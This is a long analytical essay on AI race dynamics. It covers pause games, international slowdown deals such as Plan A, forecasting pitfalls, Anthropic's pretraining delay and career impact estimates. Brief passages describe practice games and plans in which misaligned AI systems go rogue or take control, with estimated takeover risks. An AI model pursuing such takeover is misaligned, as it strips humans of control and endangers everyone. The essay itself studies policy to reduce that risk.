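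A government that expected its own pause to reduce the risk by the full 13 points would pause alone once $C$ passed about 3.3, but it should wait until $C$ passes 14. A government could also make the opposite mistake and assume that an agreement reduces the risk by only the 3 points that a lone pause achieves. If $C$ is 10 and the winner takes all, it would value an agreement at 0.32, when the agreement is worth 1.37 to each state. The unconditional probability doesn't help with either choice. Someone who thought a race and a mutual pause equally likely would put it at 8.5%, but none of these comparisons use that figure.

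The overall level of risk still matters, because the differences between the risks often grow with it. If all four risks doubled, the threshold for pausing alone in a winner-takes-all race would fall from 14 to about 6. Even if every risk rose by 30 percentage points, leaving the differences unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 9, because the winner would be less likely to survive to benefit.

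### Models of the race

Formal models of this choice go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. "Enmity", $e$, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't care who wins, while a team with $e = 1$ considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and $\mu$, so when $\mu$ is large, capability matters more relative to cutting safety.

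If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk with $n$ teams is $1-\mu/(en)$, or zero if that is negative. With $\mu$ at 1 and enmity $e$ at its maximum of 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between the two teams eliminates the risk. If two teams at maximum enmity know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team with a close competitor takes fewer safety precautions.

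The model therefore calculates the risk if everyone races, and governments could lower that risk by becoming less hostile to each other. But the model assumes that no team can decline to build, and that a disaster is no worse than losing to a rival at maximum enmity. The second assumption removes much of the reason to stop.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that restriction and replace the sliding safety level with a choice between racing and pausing. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing carries none. A "pause" here means developing with maximum safety, so a pausing state can still win, and somebody always does. Their other variables are the capability gap $\Delta$ between the frontrunner and the laggard, the winner's advantage $W$, the cost of losing control $C$, and technological uncertainty $\sigma$. When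 both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}.$$

Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by $e^{0.15/\sigma}$, which is about 4.5 when $\sigma$ is 0.1. Two equal states then face a risk of 15% if both race and 12.3% if only one pauses, almost the same as in the small example.

The game has four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, both outcomes are stable, and each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. In Subversion the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake. The formulas in the paper's appendix give these boundaries:

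| Gap | Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both race if $C$ is below | In between | Both pause if $C$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | Coordination problem | 8.9 |
| None | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Coordination problem | 5.9 |
| None | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Coordination problem | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | Only the laggard races | 3.6 |

A worse catastrophe or a smaller prize for winning moves the game towards a pause. So does more uncertainty ($\sigma$), because cutting corners then does less to improve the odds of winning. Roussel and colleagues describe $\sigma$ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their model the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so $\sigma$ only measures how much luck there is in the race.

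With $\sigma$ at 0.1, the states no longer have a coordination problem once the gap exceeds about 0.13. The problem is then that the laggard races while the frontrunner is careful. A wider gap also makes the effect of a lone pause depend heavily on which state pauses. At a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner can cut the risk from 15% to 5.7% by pausing alone, because it will often win anyway. The laggard can only cut it to 14.6%.

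### Where the 15% comes from

Roussel and colleagues explain the 15% in a footnote. They note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, and that between 38% and 51.4% of more than 2,700 surveyed researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes of comparable severity. They also cite an earlier survey that found a 31% chance of "bad or extremely bad" outcomes. They call 15% an evidence-based estimate, but say that such surveys are subject to significant model uncertainty.

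This is a weak basis, since no calculation leads from those figures to 15%. One of them is a share of researchers, not a probability, and another includes bad outcomes well short of catastrophe. Most importantly, the relevant risk in the game is the risk *if a racing state wins*, whereas the survey questions were about AI in general. A researcher who answered 5% because she expected governments to slow things down might have given a much higher figure for a race. The zero risk from pausing is also an assumption, and the game depends on the difference between the risk from racing and the risk from pausing.

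The choice of 15% also sets how much speed a state gains by racing. For equal states in a winner-takes-all race with $\sigma$ at 0.1, raising it to 30% lowers the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable from 1.6 to 0.6, but *raises* the cost at which a state should pause against a racing rival from 8.9 to 21. If the risk doubled and the speed advantage stayed the same, that second threshold would fall to about 3. A government that learned only that the technology was more dangerous would have the same speed advantage as before, so it shouldn't use the model's own setting for a 30% risk.

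Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments and the public are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful. They cite open letters, polls, safety summits and new government institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows that more people took the danger seriously, but a poll in which 61% of Americans say AI threatens humanity measures how likely they think a catastrophe is at least as much as how bad they think it would be.

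### Pausing alone and pausing together in a simulation

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) added a rival country to the simulation of development pauses described earlier. The leader still needs 18 months at full speed to go through the stages of development. The follower starts six months behind, and 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's advances. It accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. Safety research continues during a pause.

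The table gives the chance of an irreversible loss of control or a comparable catastrophe in either country. As a check, the last column gives the same chance if the leader needs 36 months at full speed instead of 18.

| | 18 months at full speed | 36 months at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 80% | 87% |
| Leader pauses alone for about 12 months | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 26% |
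| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10% |

In the main case, the leader pausing alone lowers the risk by 51 percentage points, compared with 78 for a 36-month mutual pause. In the small example, the corresponding reductions were only 3 and 13 points. Pausing alone works better in the main case because the leader keeps its lead. The follower has less and less to copy once the leader stops, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. The leader can spend those months on safety and then resume in front, giving up little of the winner's advantage. A mutual pause of the same length would lower the risk only to 27%. Agreement matters mainly because it allows a longer pause, which the leader could not take alone without being overtaken.

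A leader has less time if its rival is more self-sufficient. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

The percentages in the table assume that the danger from both countries ends once one of them finishes, for example because the winner uses its AI to prevent anyone else's from causing a catastrophe. Gan calls this a substantive assumption and doesn't derive it from the model. If the other country also finishes and can still cause a catastrophe, the risk is 99% with no pause. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it only to 94%, and a 24-month mutual pause lowers it to 79%.

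The simulation also isn't independent evidence that pausing works, because it assumes how much a pause reduces risk. The 75% risk at full speed again comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which offers that figure, and a risk of about 40% if outside assessors limit the risk each company may take, only "for the sake of example". Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause by a single developer, with no growth in computing power, also lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. The simulation therefore shows what follows for two countries if a year of safety research reduces risk by that much.

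Gan's results show why a government should not look only at the risk from its own laboratories. Gan finds that a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe in the leading country from 75% to 65% if the follower is ignored. When the follower is racing, the same ceiling raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up using a very capable and less safe system.

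### The argument that someone will build it anyway

A common objection to pausing is that someone else will build superintelligence anyway. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, quotes two versions. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a treaty would be unstable because a few months' lead could be decisive and breaking out of it would be too easy. Hunter Ash argued that a state that has paused cannot retaliate once its rival switches on a working superintelligence, so deterrence fails unless p(doom) is "well north of 50%".

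The post replies with a game in which nothing changes if neither side builds. If a catastrophe is $k$ times as bad as winning is good, a state would rather keep a mutual pause than build alone when its chance of losing control of what it builds is above $1/(1+k)$. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that this threshold is 10% if $k$ is 9 and 1% if $k$ is 99. Ash's 50% would be right only if a catastrophe were exactly as bad as winning is good.

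This answers the claim that no agreement could be stable, but not Ash's worry about a rival secretly building AI. In the post's model, a state that knows its rival is racing should race too, at any risk of catastrophe below 100%. The rival's AI would be just as dangerous whether or not the state competed, so pausing would lower the state's chance of winning without reducing the danger.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach the same result for two countries choosing between a normal and an accelerated pace. In their model, the shared harm from catastrophe is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country never gains by going slowly when its rival accelerates. They acknowledge that this would change if a second accelerating country added to the risk. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly argues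 that if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, pausing alone might be best when the risk is high.

"Someone will build it anyway" is a sound argument against pausing alone when the rival would race regardless, a second racer adds little danger, and losing the race would be very bad. The argument is stronger if the state is more careful than its rival. Suppose the state's AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's would have a 20% chance. If both race and are equally likely to win, the risk is 15%, and pausing alone raises it to 20%. However, both governments may believe they are the more careful one.

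None of this is an argument against a joint pause. People who predict that someone will build superintelligence also usually assume that their own country will keep working on it. Someone who gives a 90% chance that it will exist by 2040 has probably assumed that American companies will continue at about their present pace. To decide whether to stop, the United States needs to replace that 90% with an estimate of how likely someone else is to build superintelligence, and how soon, if American companies stop.

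Pausing could slow a rival. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is about four to eight months behind the United States but would need around a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. It adds that American companies are far from secure against theft by a state, so if the United States races to build a superhuman system, China might steal it soon afterwards.

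A pause can also change what a rival wants to do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that observe each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Both are in danger whenever the stronger company's AI is ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. In one example, a company with a small lead can keep racing or slow down to the rate at which the threshold rises. If its rival will race forever, slowing down yields 0.340 per unit of initial profit and racing yields 0.345, so the leader should race. If the rival will catch up and then slow down too, slowing down yields about 0.370.

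The rival will not always respond that way. When the danger is low, Fudenberg and Koh find that companies that start out tied at the safety threshold prefer racing together to slowing down together, so they have no reason to coordinate a slowdown. When the danger is intermediate, permanent racing and lasting restraint are both stable. When it is high enough, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains from slowing down at least briefly even if its rival never does. The companies in their model care only about profits, and a government that also counted the deaths of its citizens would have more reason to slow down.

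Whether a state should pause first depends on how likely its rival is to follow. In the small example, suppose the race is winner-takes-all and a catastrophe is 10 times as bad as a win is good. Suppose also that the rival will race if the state races, but may or may not pause if the state pauses. The outcome is worth −1.08 to the state if both race, −1.20 if only the state pauses, and 0.29 if both pause. Pausing first is therefore better than racing if the rival is more than about 8% likely to follow. If a catastrophe is only 5 times as bad as a win is good, the threshold rises to about 28%. Treating the rival's choice as fixed sets the probability that it will follow to zero, and people often do this without giving a reason.

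In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons against it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, then a race raises the risk of war between great powers as well as the risk of losing control. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather cooperate if it could rely on the other. That fits the middle range of the small example, but when a catastrophe is less than 3.9 times as bad as a win is good, trust isn't enough, because each state would gain by racing even if it knew its rival was pausing.

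Secrecy makes restraint harder even when both sides want it. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can see each other's new models only after a delay. A company that stops holding back can then build a larger lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, the companies keep holding back only if the delay is short enough.

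## Deciding whether to back an international slowdown

A government can at least choose its own policy, but most people who want an international slowdown can only make a deal more likely. A legislator, campaigner or donor may spend years working towards a deal that no government ever signs. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how much safer a deal would make the world and how much the effort raises the chance of getting one.

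### Plan A and its odds

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is probably the most detailed proposal for such a deal. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop AI systems from rapidly designing ever better successors, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the six authors don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready.

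Under the deal, each country regulates its own AI companies, but inspectors and monitoring devices let countries see what goes on in each other's data centres. Companies publish their research, including how they train their models, so outsiders can check for dangerous practices and other countries can catch up. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the group expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing AI chips, most of which sit in data centres too big to hide. Development stops for about six months while countries install the monitoring. It stops again in the 2030s, when AI matches top human experts in nearly every profession, and this pause can last until the safety problems are solved.

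Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of Plan A, discussed its odds in a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The co-authors' estimates of the chance that governments will adopt Plan A, or something like it, range from about 5% to 20%. Even if governments do adopt it, Kokotajlo puts the risk of "total catastrophe" at about 15%. He described the adoption estimates as guesses and said that people also disagree about the risk after adoption. "Total catastrophe" may cover more than AI catastrophe. In one of the group's practice games, the players carried out Plan A and got the AI systems under control, and then the American president used those systems to become a dictator.

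The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, had made a similar comparison nine months earlier. He sorted the possible futures by how much political will there is to deal with the danger:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, in close cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
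| C | The leading AI company | The company's lead of 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. A takeover is a narrower event than AI catastrophe, since it excludes cases such as a group of people using AI to create a pandemic that kills everyone. His 7% and Kokotajlo's 15% are not independent, because Greenblatt later co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others.

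### What an extra chance of a deal is worth

Suppose a deal has a 10% chance of happening, the risk of catastrophe is 15% with it, and the risk without it is 60%. The 60% is an assumption for the sake of the example. The overall risk is

$$0.10 \times 15\% + 0.90 \times 60\% = 55.5\%.$$

If the risk of catastrophe is 60% without a deal and 15% with one, each percentage point added to the probability of a deal lowers the overall risk by 0.45 points. A campaign that raises the chance of a deal from 10% to 12% would therefore lower the overall risk from 55.5% to 54.6%.

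Someone else might put the risk at 55.5% whether or not there is a deal, perhaps because they expect inspectors to miss whatever matters. They have the same overall probability, but AI risk gives them no reason to seek the deal.

One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, gave a 98% chance of extinction or the loss of any real human control if the major AI companies keep working roughly as they have been. The reader, who admitted to having only skimmed the scenario, thought that regulating the research while letting it continue would hardly lower that risk, and wanted a complete ban on new models. Suppose Plan A would lower the risk to 90%, and a ban would lower it to 20%. Raising the chance of Plan A by one percentage point would then lower the risk by 0.08 points, while raising the chance of a ban by one point would lower it by 0.78 points. On those numbers,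 the ban is the better cause even if its chance is nine times as hard to raise.

In another interview, co-author Kokotajlo put the overall chance of catastrophe at 70%. Timewell, a company that published a commentary on the interview, notes that he meant AI systems taking control, with extinction as only one possible result. If that figure and the 15% describe the same event, the risk without a deal would have to be about 73% given a 5% chance of a deal, or about 84% given a 20% chance. Each percentage point added to the chance of a deal would then reduce the overall risk by between 0.58 and 0.69 percentage points, somewhat more than in the example.

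The benefit of a deal is the risk without it minus the risk with it. A common mistake is to start from the overall risk instead, which already includes the chance that the deal happens. In the example the mistake is small, because subtracting 15% from 55.5% gives 40.5 points instead of 45. But a diplomat who thought the same deal was 80% likely would put the overall risk at 24%, and might conclude that signing it would remove only 9 points, when it would actually remove 45. The diplomat would then undervalue the deal when it most needed protecting, because the 24% already includes most of its benefit.

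Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A, according to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*. In the example, raising that estimate from 5% to 20% lowers the overall risk from 57.75% to 51%, but a deal still lowers the risk by 45 percentage points. The odds of adoption still matter because they give some idea of how much work it would take to raise them. A campaign probably can't raise the odds of a policy that has a one-in-a-million chance.

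There is still a good argument for asking about the overall risk first, because a low overall risk rules out a large benefit from a deal, unless the risk is low only because a deal is very likely. For example, if a deal has a 10% chance of happening, someone who puts the overall risk at 2% can't consistently put the risk without a deal above about 2.2%, so they can't expect a deal to reduce the risk by more than about 2.2 percentage points. If the overall risk is high, a deal might reduce it a lot, but the overall figure doesn't show whether it would.

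Campaigning for a deal also takes effort away from reducing the risk if there is no deal. In the example, the chance of no deal is 90%, so lowering the risk in that case by one point, from 60% to 59%, reduces the overall risk by 0.9 points, as much as raising the chance of a deal by two points. This may be why Greenblatt, who estimates that international cooperation is by far the safest path, concluded that effort should go mainly into Plans C and D, where a lot depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

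But a campaign for a deal can achieve something even if the deal never happens. Kokotajlo now thinks the scenario should have shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it. One rule he suggests would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, which he guesses might slow progress by 25% to 50%. Suppose a campaign adds one point to the chance of a deal and five points to the chance of such a rule, and the rule on its own would remove 5 points of risk. The campaign then reduces risk by 0.25 points through the rule, in addition to 0.45 points through the deal.

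### Why a forecast given a deal is not the effect of a deal

All these calculations require causal probabilities, meaning the risk if somebody brings a deal about or prevents one. A forecast of the risk "given a deal" can be much too high or too low.

Deals may come mainly in worlds that are already cautious. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world:

| | Chance of a deal | Risk without a deal | Risk with a deal |
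|---|---|---|---|
| Careful governments and companies | 18% | 40% | 20% |
| Reckless governments and companies | 2% | 80% | 60% |

A deal reduces risk by 20 percentage points in either kind of world. But nine out of ten deals happen in the careful worlds, so the risk is 24% given a deal and 62% given no deal. Subtracting one forecast from the other gives 38 points, nearly twice the real effect.

Deals may instead come mainly in worlds that are already alarmed:

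| | Chance of a deal | Risk without a deal | Risk with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI goes visibly wrong early on | 18% | 90% | 70% |
| AI gives little trouble | 2% | 30% | 10% |

A deal again lowers the risk by 20 percentage points in every case. This time the risk is 64% given a deal and 57% given no deal, so judging by the forecasts, a deal appears to raise the risk by 7 points.

Forecasters can avoid both errors by estimating the effect of a deal within each kind of world, then weighting it by how common that kind of world is, regardless of how often it contains a deal. This gives 20 points in both tables. It works only if the kinds of world capture everything that affects both the risk and the chance of a deal, which nobody can be sure of. A rougher method is to replace the question about the risk given a treaty with one in which the treaty is one vote short in the US Senate and the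 last senator's flight may or may not arrive in time. Forecasters estimate the risk if it does and if it doesn't. Whether the flight arrives in time has nothing to do with how dangerous AI is or how competent governments are, so the difference between the two estimates should be close to the effect of the treaty.

The AI Futures Project's practice games show the same contrast. The group has run about 100, in which players play governments, companies and AI systems. Most start a few months before AI can do AI research by itself. In those games the United States and China quite often agree to shut everything down, but usually only after an AI has gone rogue, when it is too late. About ten other games began with the two countries already in informal agreement on something like Plan A, and Kokotajlo says these went much better on average. Someone who looked only at the more common games could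 easily conclude that shutdown deals don't work.

The second set of games is closer to an experiment, because the organisers put the agreement in place instead of waiting for a disaster to produce it. The evidence is still weak, since there were only about ten games, the people running them wrote the plan, and in the group's games the person playing the AI can decide whether it is misaligned. The organisers also gave the players two governments that already wanted a deal, which a campaigner can't do. Deals that happen only because of extra campaigning will tend to involve governments that were barely willing to sign, and such governments may cheat or withdraw sooner than most. If such a deal removed only half as much risk as the one in the example, each point of probability would be worth about 0.23 points instead of 0.45.

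The same caution applies to Greenblatt's 7% and 75%. The 68-point difference doesn't measure how much raising political will from nothing to the maximum would reduce the risk, because whatever made people care so much in one future and not in the other may also affect the risk. If people cared because AI had already done something terrible, his Plan A futures contain the more dangerous technology, and 68 points may understate the benefit of political will. The figure may overstate that benefit if they cared because they were sensible people who would have been careful anyway.

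### The case against slowing down

Some of the best arguments against a long delay come from people who support a shorter one. Alexander's main worry about going too slowly is that the deal would fall apart. Russia's war in Ukraine led to the suspension of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in 2026. He says the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Hidden chips are another problem, because the group calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could eventually become decisive, though it would need more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, inspectors can't rule one out.

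If a deal collapsed, the world could be worse off than if there had never been one. Plan A lets countries keep building data centres, so if racing resumed, Kokotajlo says companies might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they would have had otherwise. For that reason, under the plan each side would be able to destroy the other's new data centres. But much of the economy would run on them by then, and governments might not be willing to destroy them. Tom Davidson, another researcher, has proposed restricting new computing power and letting software improve instead, so that companies would have less computing power if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, though he points out that algorithms can't be uninvented.

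Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60% if nobody signs a deal, 5% if a deal holds, and 75% if it collapses. A one-in-seven chance of collapse then gives the 15% risk in the example. If the chance of collapse is 50%, the risk is 40%, and the deal reduces it by 20 percentage points instead of 45. The deal increases the risk only if the chance of collapse is above about 79%. The history of arms control therefore weakens the case for a deal considerably but doesn't overturn it, as long as the risk without a deal really is as high as 60%.

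A badly designed deal is more likely to end this way. In one practice game, the players limited computing power but left out transparency. Few people could work with the AI systems, so safety research made little progress. Then a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI systems took over. Kokotajlo recalls this sort of thing happening about twice.

Delaying AI also gives other dangers time to grow. Alexander lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics, falling birth rates and increasingly dysfunctional politics, all of which a friendly superintelligence might help with. He doesn't worry much about them compared with dangerous AI in five years, but he expects them to overtake it if the delay is long enough. Suppose superintelligence would arrive at once without a deal and ten years later with one, and would end these other dangers if it goes well. If the deal lowers the AI risk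 from 60% to 15%, the delay is a mistake only if the other dangers carry a risk of more than 7% a year of something as bad as an AI catastrophe. For someone who thinks the deal would lower the AI risk only from 20% to 15%, the threshold is about 0.6% a year. Whether the other dangers exceed that lower threshold could easily depend on whether a nuclear war that humanity survives counts as equally bad.

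A delay also postpones AI's benefits, including medicine that would have saved lives. Alexander concedes that preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make. He replies that Plan A postpones superintelligence but not most of what people want from AI. In the scenario, AI at the level of human experts is enough to bring rapid cures for diseases and an economy that roughly doubles every year. This reply will convince only people who already expect AI to be that powerful. Someone who finds such growth absurd will think the plan imposes ten years of inspections and restrictions for very little benefit. Alexander agrees that he is wrong about everything if AI brings only modest innovations in the 2040s.

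Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These are separate claims and need separate probabilities. Whether a pause is feasible affects how much an hour of campaigning can achieve, but not what a deal would be worth. Whether it is desirable depends on the risk with and without a deal and on what would be lost by delaying. Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. The first is mostly an objection to pausing alone, since a deal that both sides can verify holds the authoritarian state back too. The third matters most for a verified deal, because if companies can make AI safe without extra time, there is little risk for a deal to remove.

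### A six-week delay

Amodei nonetheless announced a delay of his own on November 30, 2026. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic will delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if progress on safety was not good enough by January. He called six weeks substantial because American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

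Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the delay. Such a small effect is plausible because a company that starts one training run late can continue its other research, and its rivals don't stop at all.

We can't judge whether the delay was a good idea from the overall risk or from the risk if someone builds superintelligence, because both would be nearly the same without the delay. We need to know how much the delay changed the risk, which we can estimate roughly from Gan's simulation. In the simulation, a month's pause at the start of the dangerous period removed about 0.117 of hazard, so two and a half days would remove about 0.01. That would lower a 75% risk by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is tiny next to 75% but large for something one company can do in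 six weeks. The estimate relies on Gan's assumption that safety research is very productive.

The estimate of 2 to 3 days covers only lost time. Spending the six weeks making Anthropic's models harder to steal could lower the risk without postponing anything. The delay could also influence other people. In the example above, raising the chance of an international deal by about half a percentage point would be worth as much as that quarter-point.

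Anthropic's influence on other companies might be good or bad. Amodei believes that Anthropic can set an example of responsible practice, which competition then pushes other companies to copy. He says, for instance, that rivals become much more interested in a safety measure after a few job candidates turn them down and mention the measure. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this works to some extent. But he objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race. He also considers the standard it sets woefully inadequate. If he is right, a short delay might do harm by making the race look responsible.

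Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had also told investors in October that it had decided to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month, to protect its models against theft. So the delay was already under way for security reasons before the November essay, which can't have caused most of it.

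This matters for its value as an example. Kokotajlo argues that China is more likely to take talks seriously if the United States has already made sacrifices by limiting its own companies. A rival company would presumably reason the same way about Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily see what Anthropic gave up, and its shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement. (An index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.) If Anthropic let an outside auditor record the planned and actual start of each training run, its competitors would at least know that it had given something up.

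## Choosing a career

A treaty might change the risk of catastrophe by tens of percentage points. One person's choice of job will change it by far less, and may mean giving up a career they would have liked better. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that this person should ask how likely they are to avert a catastrophe. That probability can be very low even when the probability of catastrophe is high.

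In a Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises something so valuable that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing over a wallet. Some people think AI safety recruits this way. A common answer is that it can't be a mugging, because p(doom) is high. Thornley replies with a story in which God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for a wallet. The risk of hell is 50%, but that is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

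Thornley still thinks that a real person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to act on, because the situation is unsettled and almost anyone can reach a president or the head of an AI company through a chain of about four people. These connections are weak evidence, since people who want AI to go faster have them too, and being connected to a president doesn't show that the president would listen.

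In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one reader defended the common answer, arguing that people usually give it when the question is whether a country should act, and that it is reasonable to assume a government could reduce a large risk if it tried. Thornley accepted this. So a high p(doom) can help justify a national safety programme without showing that any particular graduate should join it.

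### Estimates of one person's effect

Several people have tried to put a number on what one more worker achieves. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, an older forum post, assumes that a field of 100,000 people could lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people. In a field of $n$ people, one more then lowers the risk by about

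$$\frac{0.20}{n \ln(100{,}000)}.$$

The post's figure of 49 in a million is based on an assumed field of 350 people. The field had grown to roughly 1,100 people by 2025, and the same formula gives 16 in a million for that size.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, from April 2026, divides the field's total effect by the number of researchers. Its median case is a 50% chance that 2,500 researchers lower the risk by 5 percentage points, and its low case is a 1% chance that 10,000 researchers lower it by 1 percentage point.

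In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a University of Pennsylvania student choosing a career assumed that each doubling of all the safety research ever done removes 5% of whatever risk there is. A new graduate would add 1.7 researcher-years to a total of about 15,000, and only 30% of those 1.7 years would be work that nobody else would have done. The student started from a 0.75% risk of catastrophe and attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member of the group pointed out that its estimate was 25%. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration and warns that other inputs may be wrong too.

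| Estimate | Main assumptions | Risk removed by one more person |
|---|---|---|
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* | Field of 350 | 49 in a million |
| Same formula | Field of 1,100 | 16 in a million |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, median | Field of 2,500 | 10 in a million |
| *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, corrected | Risk of 25% | 0.6 in a million |
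| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, low | Field of 10,000 | 0.01 in a million |

The highest figure is almost 5,000 times the lowest, and nobody has measured the inputs that matter most. The figures of 10 and 0.01 in a million are also averages, and a newcomer usually adds less than the average. A commenter made this objection to an earlier estimate, Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022), arguing that the first 500 people probably achieve much more than half of what 1,000 would. In the logarithmic model, the average effect per person in a field of 1,100 is seven times what the next person adds.

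The student's mistake also shows that p(doom) matters to the choice. In that model, a career's effect is proportional to the risk, so correcting 0.75% to 25% makes the career 33 times as valuable. Thornley argues that the risk is only one of the inputs.

The value of taking a job also depends on who would get it otherwise. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says people can move into AI safety within months, but that many of the jobs are very competitive. If the runner-up would have done the work 90% as well, taking the job adds only a tenth of what it seems to. The student's 30% is a guess, based partly on figures from MATS, a training programme. Applications there grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people working in research grows 1.25-fold. This seems to be evidence that newcomers are easier to replace, since more applicants for each post should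 make it easier to find a good runner-up, but the student took it as evidence that a newcomer isn't fully replaceable.

### Too small to act on?

If a catastrophe would kill everyone alive, lowering its probability by 10 in a million saves about 80,000 lives on average, and even 0.01 in a million saves 80. These figures leave out future generations, so the case for such a career doesn't depend on the astronomical stakes used in Pascal's mugging. Whether work on another cause would save more lives is a separate calculation. But by far the most likely result is that the person works for decades without changing whether a catastrophe happens, so someone can accept the arithmetic and still not want to spend a career on a one in 100,000 chance of preventing one.

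*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* answers that people routinely act on chances this small and consider it ordinary prudence. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failures cause fatal crashes on fewer than one in a million flights, yet pilots rehearse for engine failure and plan for it before every take-off. A single vote in a large election often has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive. The post suggests that a chance of at least one in a million should not raise the worry about mugging at all. The top three rows of the table meet that standard, and the bottom two don't.

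The post also explains why a strict cut-off is awkward. The danger of crossing a road once without looking is tiny, so a person who ignored tiny dangers would never look, and over a lifetime the danger would add up. A LessWrong reader made a similar point about Thornley's stranger. If a huge number of people could each hand over a wallet, and together they would certainly save everyone, it would be absurd for all of them to refuse because each contribution was small. This supports having a safety field of some size, but it doesn't show that the field needs one more person now, because each newcomer adds less than the last.

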